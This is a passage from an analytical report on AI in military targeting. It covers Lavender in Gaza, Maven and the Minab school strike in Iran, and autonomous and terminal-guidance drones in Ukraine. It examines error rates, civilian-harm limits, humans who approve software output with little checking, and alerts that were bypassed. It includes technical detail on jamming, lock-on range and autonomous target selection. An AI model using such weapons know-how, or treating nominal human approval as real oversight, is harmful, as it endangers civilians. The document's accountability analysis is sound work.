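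Multiplying the two figures gives 3,700 people listed by mistake, but this estimate is unreliable because the sources don't say which threshold the staff tested, and the number of names rose and fell with it. Abraham's article is also unclear about what counted as a correct answer. It describes the test as measuring affiliation with Hamas, then treats the remaining 10 per cent as people outside its military wing. Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and civil servants, so many people could be affiliated with it without being fighters. The size of the sample is a smaller problem, since 400 names would be enough to put the accuracy between about 87 and 93 per cent.

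Lavender could name a target correctly and still lead the air force to the wrong man. B. said that most of its mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, whose home was then bombed. The war probably also made the scores less reliable, because frequent changes of phone and address, which may be suspicious in peacetime, are common among families displaced by bombing. This would be another case of distribution shift.

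Some officers defended the list. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a fair argument for consistency, but testing it would require the error rate of analysts choosing junior fighters without Lavender, and neither investigation gives one. The Post does report that an internal audit found a different tool, used for processing language, less accurate than a human officer.

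### How carefully did officers check it?

B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because the armed wings have no women. He described himself as having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Checking the target's sex could reveal that a phone now belonged to a woman, but not that the software had marked a civilian man by mistake, however long B. spent on it.

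The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. The IDF said it does not use AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist, and that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel has also likened the system to a glorified Excel sheet.

The denial that software predicts who is a militant is hard to believe. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. He said his unit set the threshold, and stressed that people made the final decisions. Three people familiar with the systems also described Lavender's scores to the Post. The directives may well require independent checks, but that doesn't show that officers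 carried them out.

The Post found much more variation than B. described. Vetting a target from Lavender or Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the army began requiring only one piece of human intelligence, instead of two, to confirm a Lavender prediction. Some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without confirming the prediction at all, and at certain times the only check required was that the target was male.

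Kahn and colleagues argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. They also cite the Post's article in calling the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect", but this claim goes further than the article does. The Post's findings count against 20 seconds as a general standard, but they support B.'s account that checking the target's sex was sometimes enough. B. was describing his own work on junior targets, and the three-minute minimum may come from other analysts or other weeks.

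Their point about commanders is stronger, and Abraham's own sources support it. The sources say the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's judgment as an order. An officer who obeys such an instruction is following his commanders' decision to delegate targeting to the software and its threshold, not showing automation bias. Training him to be more sceptical would have changed little unless he also had permission to reject names.

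A shortage of staff does not seem to explain the shortest checks either. According to the Post, about 300 soldiers kept the target centre running around the clock. If each worked eight hours a day for 35 days, they had more than five hours for each of the 15,000 targets the army attacked, or more than two hours for each of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list. They also had other work, and their workload must have come in bursts, but two hours is far longer than 20 seconds.

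Nobody outside the army knows how many strikes followed such a brief check. One officer who spoke to Abraham said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, about when others say the army approved automatic use of the list. Another said tens of thousands of people went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, which concludes that the army favoured speed over accuracy, accepts that outsiders can't fully verify such claims without access to the systems.

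### How much civilian harm did commanders accept?

At 1 p.m. on 7 October, Israel's military leadership issued an order allowing mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike, according to the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024). The army reportedly approved automatic use of Lavender's list about two weeks later, so the software can't have been the reason for the order. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed but said it had followed the law, Country News reported.

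Abraham's sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. The army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a battalion or brigade commander. A former legal adviser to the Israeli military told the Post that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for a senior militant. An American general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of US Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

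A limit also depends on counting the people inside. For a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, one unit estimated occupancy by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower and dividing by the number of people thought to live in the district. At 25 per cent or less, the screen showed green and the building could go to a commander for a decision. The soldier who described this to the Post objected that the count missed children without phones and anyone whose battery had run out. If half the people still there had no working phone, a reading of 25 per cent would mean 50 per cent of the residents were at home. Even if the average for the district was correct, an individual building could be much fuller.

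Suppose, again with invented figures, that an army carries out 1,000 strikes, that 10 per cent of its targets are civilians, and that each strike kills its target and ten civilian bystanders. The strikes kill 10,100 civilians. A perfect check of the targets' identities would cancel 100 strikes and save 1,100 civilians. It would not save the other 9,000, who die in strikes on correctly identified fighters. Halving the number of bystanders killed in each strike would save 5,000 civilians.

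Ben Daniel argues that AI nevertheless made killing on this scale possible, because the army would otherwise have run out of targets. Two of the Post's sources partly support this, saying the army used Gospel to refill a target list that had run low. Commanders could have bombed heavily without either system, but they would have had fewer named targets to justify their strikes. By February 2026, Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths. Its figures don't separate civilians from fighters, so they can't show how many of the dead were on Lavender's list.

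Abraham and Szor (2026) go further in *‘NAZA’*, which describes their documentary of the same name. They interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers for the film, most of them intelligence officers. They report that the intended target often turned out not to be in the house, and conclude that civilians were killed deliberately. The IDF had already denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The film adds detail on how officers calculated expected deaths, but it is not a fully independent check on the 2024 investigation, because the two share a journalist and some of the film's testimony had already appeared in his articles.

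### What the law asks of the person who approves

International humanitarian law, the law of war, requires anyone who approves an attack to distinguish fighters from civilians, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The IDF says that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets. Most lawyers would agree, but they disagree about who counts as a member. The International Committee of the Red Cross includes only people whose continuing role is to fight, which normally excludes police officers and rescue workers. Choosing who counted as a "Hamas operative" in Lavender's training data was therefore a legal decision as well as a technical one.

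Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The law sets no number. A limit of 20 civilian deaths can be reasonable if it sends cases above it to a more senior officer, as the American limits did. It becomes a legal problem if nobody weighs the cases below it, because killing a junior fighter may bring too little advantage to justify 20 deaths, or even five. Abraham's sources say nobody weighed this for junior targets. The IDF says it assesses each target individually.

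The approving officer must also take feasible precautions, including doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target proves to be civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and one of Abraham's sources argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. That argument would be persuasive if the target were a rocket crew about to fire, but it is much weaker for a man asleep at home, especially when other analysts were spending hours on a target. Three sources also said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save more expensive bombs. The IDF replied that its aircraft can release unguided bombs precisely and that most of the munitions it used were guided.

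Woodcock and Rehak argue that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of the law. A known error rate alone doesn't prove this, since human analysts also make mistakes and the law doesn't demand certainty. Their argument is much stronger if officers knew that civilians were on the list and had orders not to check the list for them.

Lawyers judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time, and the IDF is right that later casualty figures alone don't determine whether a strike was lawful. But the commander needs to know what kind of information it is. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) recommends telling Danish commanders enough about a system's training, testing and risks to meet this standard. According to the Post, reports to senior Israeli commanders did not show whether a recommendation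 came from an algorithm or a human source, so a commander reading one had no reason to ask which threshold had produced the name.

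## Maven and the strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The school occupied a building that had once been part of a naval base, and American records still listed it as military. The Maven Smart System, the software at the centre of US targeting, recommended the site for the opening day. The error began in a database that both Maven and the officers who approved the strike relied on, whereas Lavender's errors often began with the software's own estimates of who was a fighter.

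### What Maven recommends and what people approve

The software company Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's earlier work on drone video. The system analyses data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that it recommends a course of action (a candidate plan), the unit that should attack and the munition to use.

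Officers still approve the targets. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, American doctrine leaves the decision to strike to commanders, who must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Formally, Maven is therefore a decision-support system with a human in the loop. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions", ABC 17 News reported.

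According to a widely repeated figure, about 20 people using Maven can do targeting work that took some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If a staff handles 1,000 targets in a twelve-hour day, each target gets 24 hours of staff time with 2,000 people and a little over 14 minutes with 20. Much of the time saved was probably clerical, but an analyst copying an old record by hand might notice its date. The comparison also leaves out how many of the targets were wrong.

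American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. By the White House's count, they had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Maven supported almost all of the strikes. In March, during the war, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding.

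Maven also contains Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, and accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran. None of these accounts connects Claude to the Minab record.

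Maven can also misread images. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Those figures are old for software of this kind. They also have little bearing on Minab, because no published account describes Maven mistaking a picture of a school for one of a barracks.

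### How a school stayed on the target list

The school stood on the same block as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images examined by the New York Times show that a fence was built between the two between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were removed, three public entrances were opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

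American target records were not kept up to date. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the military's authoritative target database, MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. Congress's auditor, GAO, listed technical and operational risks to MARS in a 2020 report. Old entries were already a familiar problem. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

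One analyst noticed the change at Minab and noted it in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB, so the people who later assembled the strike never saw the note. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which focused on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

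Planners reportedly used imagery that was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. Commercial pictures from 2018 already show the painted walls and a football pitch, so the imagery's age alone doesn't explain the mistake unless the military's picture was much less clear. Somebody may have looked at a visible playground that was already labeled "military", or nobody may have looked closely.

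As the war approached, the DIA passed the entry, with a code marking the building as a military target, to US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Centcom's officers are responsible for checking what they receive, and intelligence officers are expected to update old DIA data with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. An optional procedure called target vetting also checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone began the vetting.

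The platform used to develop targets carried repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Analysts could not update everything before the strikes began.

Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation whose sources were officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. The department's staff for reducing civilian harm, who might also have intervened, had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent over recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

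Staff then entered the site into Maven with the other candidates, and the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken.

### The strike and the dead

Saturday is a working day in Iran, and the school was open that morning. After news of attacks on Tehran, the staff decided to close it and began phoning parents, but many children were still inside when missiles hit the area at about 11.20. Two of the missiles struck the school. According to Bloomberg's sources, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit it.

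Counts of the dead vary. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives figures from Minab's prosecutor and from independent investigators. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials, while the New York Times cites only Iranian officials. The highest total comes from Iranian state media, quoted in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July).

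| Who gave the figure | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators | 157 | 123 |
| UN and Iranian officials | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
| Iranian officials | At least 175 | Most of them |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |

The death toll seems most likely to be in the high 150s. The number 168 appears once as the total and once as the number of children, so somebody may have confused the two. The prosecutor's figure is easier to check than a bare total because it is broken down by group, including 26 teachers and seven parents. Airwars, a research group, has published the names and ages of the people killed.

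### Was AI to blame?

In March, officials mostly doubted that AI was to blame for the strike. People briefed on the preliminary findings told the New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data software were at fault. The officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed a common human error. Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that an intelligence error on the target list had probably caused the strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) based the conclusion in his title on interviews with former military officials and people who knew parts of the bombing campaign.

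That view has precedents. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because its maps were out of date. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. The bombing killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were overstretched. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) recalls two later American strikes in Afghanistan, which killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021.

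In September, officials involved in the inquiry described three failures to Bloomberg: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much reliance on Maven. Some users at Centcom had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

Torpey reports Palantir's reply that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software was at fault. According to two people who know Palantir's contracts, the government is mainly responsible for the data. If so, Maven may have worked as intended, as Aegis did in 1988, but its users may have misunderstood what it checked.

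The March and September accounts conflict less than they appear to from the headlines. In March the investigators wanted to know whether a machine had produced the error. It had not, because the false entry was years old. Bloomberg's sources were explaining why nobody caught it. They also spoke when the report was nearly complete, while the March officials spoke less than two weeks into the inquiry, so the later account deserves more weight on this point. But all of these people were anonymous, and several of the organisations involved would benefit if others were blamed. Blaming old DIA data rather than skipped checks would be more favourable to Centcom and less favourable to the DIA.

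The conflict between Bloomberg's sources and CNN's is harder to resolve. Bloomberg's sources describe something very like automation bias, in which people took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the records were sound. CNN's sources say that there were alerts and that senior commanders went ahead anyway. If CNN's sources are right, those commanders did not trust the software too much, because they overrode a warning.

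Both could be true, because an analyst working in Maven may have seen no flag beside the Minab entry while commanders knew that many of their records were old. These two problems need different remedies. Better alerts would help the analyst, but a commander in a hurry can dismiss them, as Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, blames the command more than the software. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. His account weakens the defence that human experts checked the software's output, because there may have been too few of them even before the cuts to civilian-harm staff.

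Maven most likely contributed by letting a small staff process more targets without a matching increase in the number they could verify. The Belgrade case shows that people can make the same mistake without Maven. But if the share of outdated records stays the same, an army that strikes ten times as many targets will make roughly ten times as many such mistakes.

Torpey also reports a case in which AI did produce the false information. A special operations analyst used a chatbot that wrongly identified a Chinese-flagged ship as carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and US forces nearly boarded it. Anyone who asked for the chatbot's evidence should have found none, whereas at Minab they would have found an official entry in the military's own database.

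### An inquiry that nobody outside has read

After a strike, American analysts normally assess the damage in three stages. For the Minab strike, they finished the first two within a week, and the results indicated that the United States had hit the school. In the third stage, usually the DIA's job, analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this third stage by early July, which Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a notable strike.

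The sources suspected damage control. A year earlier, a similar DIA review had contradicted President Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official instead told CNN that a separate investigation by a general from outside Centcom had replaced the third stage. The general submitted findings in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

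Centcom allowed only a handful of officers to see what the interviews with those involved had revealed, though some of it could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets. About 12,000 of the 13,000 targets in the White House's count came after the first day, many of them presumably from the same databases. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* argues that grave civilian harm should trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public account. In the Iran war, even a short pause to check the age of the remaining records could have prevented a repeat.

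Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. On 19 May Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" it with an American missile, according to Shalev. More than 120 House Democrats had asked Hegseth in March what part Maven and other AI tools played, and senators demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The Pentagon had not released it by early December.

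In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the United States had failed in its legal duty to verify targets, which Human Rights Watch (2026) had pointed to in March, and had acted recklessly while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. If CNN's sources are right, the bypassed alerts would support the finding that the United States was aware of this risk. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States does not target civilians, and the Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report.

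On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). At Minab, people approved the strike although they had several ways to find the mistake, so the problem there was more specific than speed in general.

### What human approval could have caught

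An officer who read only the database entry could not have caught the error, but the information needed to stop the strike existed, and some of it was public.

| Possible check | What it would probably have shown | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Read the entry in the target database | A military site | Officers relied on it |
| Check the age of the intelligence | That it was years out of date | Commanders reportedly bypassed the alerts |
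| Obtain a new satellite image | Separate entrances and a sports field | Planners reportedly used one about seven years old |
| Search the internet | The school's website and its place on Google Maps | No published account says that anyone did |
| Search other intelligence systems | The analyst's remarks from 2019 | The remarks never reached the planners |
| Ask the civilian-harm team | Possibly any of the above | Nobody on the team reviewed the site before launch |

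The age of a record is useful even to a reviewer who has no other source, because it shows which entries are likeliest to be wrong. If a fraction a of buildings changes use each year, the chance that an entry t years old is out of date is

1 − (1 − a)ᵗ

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.5 per cent. About 5 of every 1,000 entries that staff verified a year ago would then be wrong, compared with about 49 of every 1,000 that nobody had verified for ten years. A commander with limited staff should therefore have them first check the entries that have gone longest without verification, which is roughly what the bypassed alerts were for.

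There was more time to check targets than the compressed schedule suggested, because buildings don't move and the United States had been gathering forces in the region for weeks. If a proper check with fresh imagery and a search of public sources takes half an hour, 1,000 targets need 500 hours. Ten people could finish in just over six working days, while the one person left on Centcom's civilian-harm team would need about 63. The larger team might not have seen this site, but it could have checked a list of that length before the war.

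Planners could have left an unverified building for a later day. Commanders had a reason to hurry, since hitting many sites at once makes it harder for an enemy to move weapons or shoot back, and target lists change up to the last moment, but neither is a good reason to strike such a building on the first morning.

The main reported change since the strike is more automated checking. Palantir has added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for reasons to disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. Targeting experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times also favour automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

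A comparison with Google Maps would very likely have caught the error at Minab, and software could make that comparison for every target in seconds. Having software reread the same intelligence is a weaker check. At Minab it would have found no inconsistency, because it could read only the old entry and not the analyst's contradictory remarks, which were in a tool it could not access. How well this check works therefore depends heavily on whether the military has connected its databases. When Bloomberg asked the DIA about its systems, a spokesperson did not directly address their flaws.

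The new flags could also make reviewers less careful about everything the software doesn't flag. If 50 of 1,000 targets have stale records and reviewers catch 35 per cent of them unaided, the students' rate in Skitka's first experiment, about 33 get through. If the software flags 60 per cent of the stale records and reviewers stop checking the rest, 20 get through. If it flags only 30 per cent and reviewers stop checking the rest, 35 get through, slightly more than without the software. The last two figures hold only if commanders act on the flags.

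The phrase "some anomalies" leaves out how many stale records the software missed, so it doesn't show what share the software catches. Centcom could measure that share by planting entries it knows to be out of date. Palantir built the new features after the Minab strike and may well have tried them on the Minab entry, so a fair test would need records the company has never seen.

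## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without a link to the operator

The officers who approved the Minab strike had time to check the target, but a drone pilot in Ukraine often can't check the end of an attack because enemy jamming has cut the radio link by then. Software must then steer the drone over the last few hundred metres, or the attack fails. This reason for delegation is different from a missile's speed or a long list of targets.

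A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if the jammer and the pilot's transmitter are equally powerful, the noise reaching the drone is stronger than the commands by a factor of

(distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

If a pilot flies a drone at a vehicle 8 km away with a jammer on its roof, the drone might receive the jammer's noise and the pilot's commands at equal strength halfway there. At 500 metres from the vehicle, the noise would then be 225 times stronger than the commands. Real links can tolerate some noise by hopping between frequencies, but they still tend to fail near the target, where the pilot needs them most.

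### From lock to impact

Many of these weapons are FPV (first-person-view) drones, small aircraft that carry explosives and are flown by a pilot using video from an onboard camera. In a typical attack, the pilot finds a vehicle, decides that it belongs to the enemy, marks it on the screen and switches on the guidance. The software stores an image of the vehicle, finds the patch that best matches it in each new frame, and steers towards that patch. The drone can therefore follow a moving vehicle and continue the attack when the link to the pilot fails. Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) calls this tracking method machine vision. Engineers call this last stage of the attack terminal guidance.

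The pilot has made both the targeting decision and the engagement decision. The software then steers the drone and checks that the object in the picture is still the one the pilot chose. The pilot is in the loop until the lock, on the loop while the link lasts, and out of the loop once the link fails. After that, the pilot can't call the drone back, just as an artillery crew can't call back a shell. Unlike a shell, though, the drone could switch from a tank to the tractor beside it.

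Locking on early protects the drone from more of the jamming, at a price. A camera whose picture is W pixels wide, with a field of view of angle θ, shows an object of width s at distance d as about

Ws ÷ (2d × tan(θ/2)) pixels

The table assumes a picture 1,280 pixels wide, a 90-degree view, a vehicle 5 metres across and a drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour.

| Distance at lock | Width of the vehicle in the picture | Time to impact |
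|---|---|---|
| 2,000 m | 1.6 pixels | 80 seconds |
| 500 m | 6.4 pixels | 20 seconds |
| 100 m | 32 pixels | 4 seconds |

A Ukrainian developer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres, which is unsurprising if a vehicle at that distance is six pixels wide. The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics advertises a lock-on range of 2,000 metres. Locking on from that distance would require a sharper camera than the one in the table, or a lens with a narrower field of view, and the drone could then fly for more than a minute without a person controlling it.

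### How common is it?

Terminal guidance, in which a drone locks on to a target that an operator has already chosen, is now used at scale. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation published in August, describes it as the only use of machine vision that had reached scale. In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment described drones completing their missions after losing the link. The newsletter Trench Art also reports widespread adoption in Ukrainian units. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War had judged that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Both had turned instead to fibre-optic drones, which trail a thin cable that a jammer cannot affect.

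Exact figures are scarce. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimated in early 2025 that about 0.5 per cent of the drones Ukraine bought had AI guidance, and said the military wanted at least half to have it that year, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Ukraine has not published the share it reached. In September 2026 its defence ministry said that hits using AI guidance had risen tenfold since January but gave no starting number, so the rise could have been from 1 to 10 per cent of all hits, or from 4 to 40. The ministry also counted more than 70 AI and machine-vision systems in use, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Міноборони та Brave1 провели масштабне випробування БпЛА з АІ-донаведенням* (2026).

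Russia's share is even harder to estimate. Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light drone with target homing, in May 2025. Two months later, they had added machine learning to the larger Lancet but had not scaled up its use, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update* (2025). By November 2026, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026) described Russian drones and missiles already in use against Ukraine that lock on automatically and keep guiding themselves after the link fails.

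### Hit rates and wrong objects

Bondar estimated that an AI-guided drone is three or four times as likely to hit its target as a remote-controlled one, which is possible only if remote-controlled drones hit at most a quarter to a third of the time. Breaking Defense foresaw a twelvefold increase in killing power if Ukraine met its goal. But if half of a fixed number of drones became three or four times as effective, total hits would rise only by a factor of 2 to 2.5, so the rest of the increase would have to come from buying more drones.

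The Bumblebee, a quadcopter made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, has a direct-hit rate above 70 per cent, according to published figures. The figures don't show who counted the hits or which targets the crews picked. Crews who use a guided drone only on easy targets, such as trucks parked in the open, will get a higher rate than crews who use it on everything.

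The ministry's trial in September 2026 is better evidence, because seven manufacturers faced the same task. Each drone had to fly 2 km, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass, and six of the seven passed, according to InternetUA's *Дрони з машинним зором* (2026). A drone that hits with probability p on each attempt passes with probability

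3p² − 2p³

so one that hits half the time passes half the time, and one that hits 80 per cent of the time still fails about once in ten. If all seven were equally good, six passes would fit a hit rate of roughly 76 per cent. Even that is a clear advance on May 2025, when the same developer who complained about cameras said that guidance struggled with moving targets. But the published conditions include no jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles. The battlefield has all three, which makes distribution shift likely.

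Film from January 2024 shows a Lancet locking on to an armoured vehicle, then veering off at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. One plausible cause is drift, in which the software's stored image of the target gradually takes in more of the background. The vehicle grows in the picture as the drone approaches, so the software has to keep updating that image, and each update can add to the error. The Institute for the Study of War quotes the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, who blamed weak algorithms for slow progress in 2024. He also noted that Russia placed jammers along the front line instead of beside targets, which made it hard to keep a connection after launch. Terminal guidance doesn't help if the pilot loses the picture before finding a target to lock on to.

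Neither country publishes how often target locks fail or how often its drones strike decoys. If a pilot mistakes an inflatable tank for a real one and marks it, the guidance will steer the drone into it. When the drone chooses its own target, a decoy has to fool only the software.

### Drones that choose for themselves

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Oleksii Svirin, Roman Karpii and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage concluded that its operators had programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where its software was meant to pick a target, probably propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and blew up beside it, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental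 Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Bondar called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system killed civilians.

The Molniya drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for an operator, and none of the group of about six was transmitting. They contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. One module was unencrypted and held terrain images and code listing the kinds of object that the software could recognise and attack. The code suggests that the drones chose their targets. The missing antennas show only that nobody was steering, since a drone flying blindly to fixed coordinates wouldn't need them either. All of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, though reporters photographed the modules in two other drones. Meduza notes that the New York Times article did not show the wreckage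 of the drone that killed the three.

If the reconstruction is right, people made the targeting decision when they sent an armed drone to a petrol station in a city, and they left the software to choose an object within it. The immediate failure was in flying, since the software never got the drone to the tanks. A pilot with a working link might have avoided the building, or seen the people there and attacked anyway.

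This was probably not an isolated flight. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the deaths, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported large numbers of them there. In May 2025, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare expert had already described Russian drones that flew in groups of two to six, chose targets and needed no operator to authorise the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day. That report suggests the technology existed before 2026, but it offers less physical evidence than the Zaporizhzhia wreckage.

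Ukraine is testing similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said that a drone that chooses targets without any radio connection had made trial strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but was not in mass production (Kramer, 2026, *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*). The defence ministry says that people make the decision to attack, as does Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), which quotes soldiers. This is compatible with Fedorov's account if "the decision" means launching the drone into an area rather than approving a particular target. The Bumblebee drone shows how small the difference between these two arrangements is, since soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade say that it can pick a specific target out of a database and work with or without a pilot (LB.ua, 2026, *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо*).

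The evidence for another Ukrainian claim is much weaker. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the drone maker Aero Center, said in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had once flown to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, switched to a "Terminator mode" and killed Russian soldiers whom the software had selected. He is the only witness, and he has a commercial interest in the claim. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates the test to about mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits Bakhmut in 2023 better than Chasiv Yar in 2024, when Ukraine was defending the town. GOGOL-M, a Ukrainian "mother drone", is said to carry two FPV drones up to 300 km and find targets for them, but the Institute for the Study of War called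 its actual autonomy unclear.

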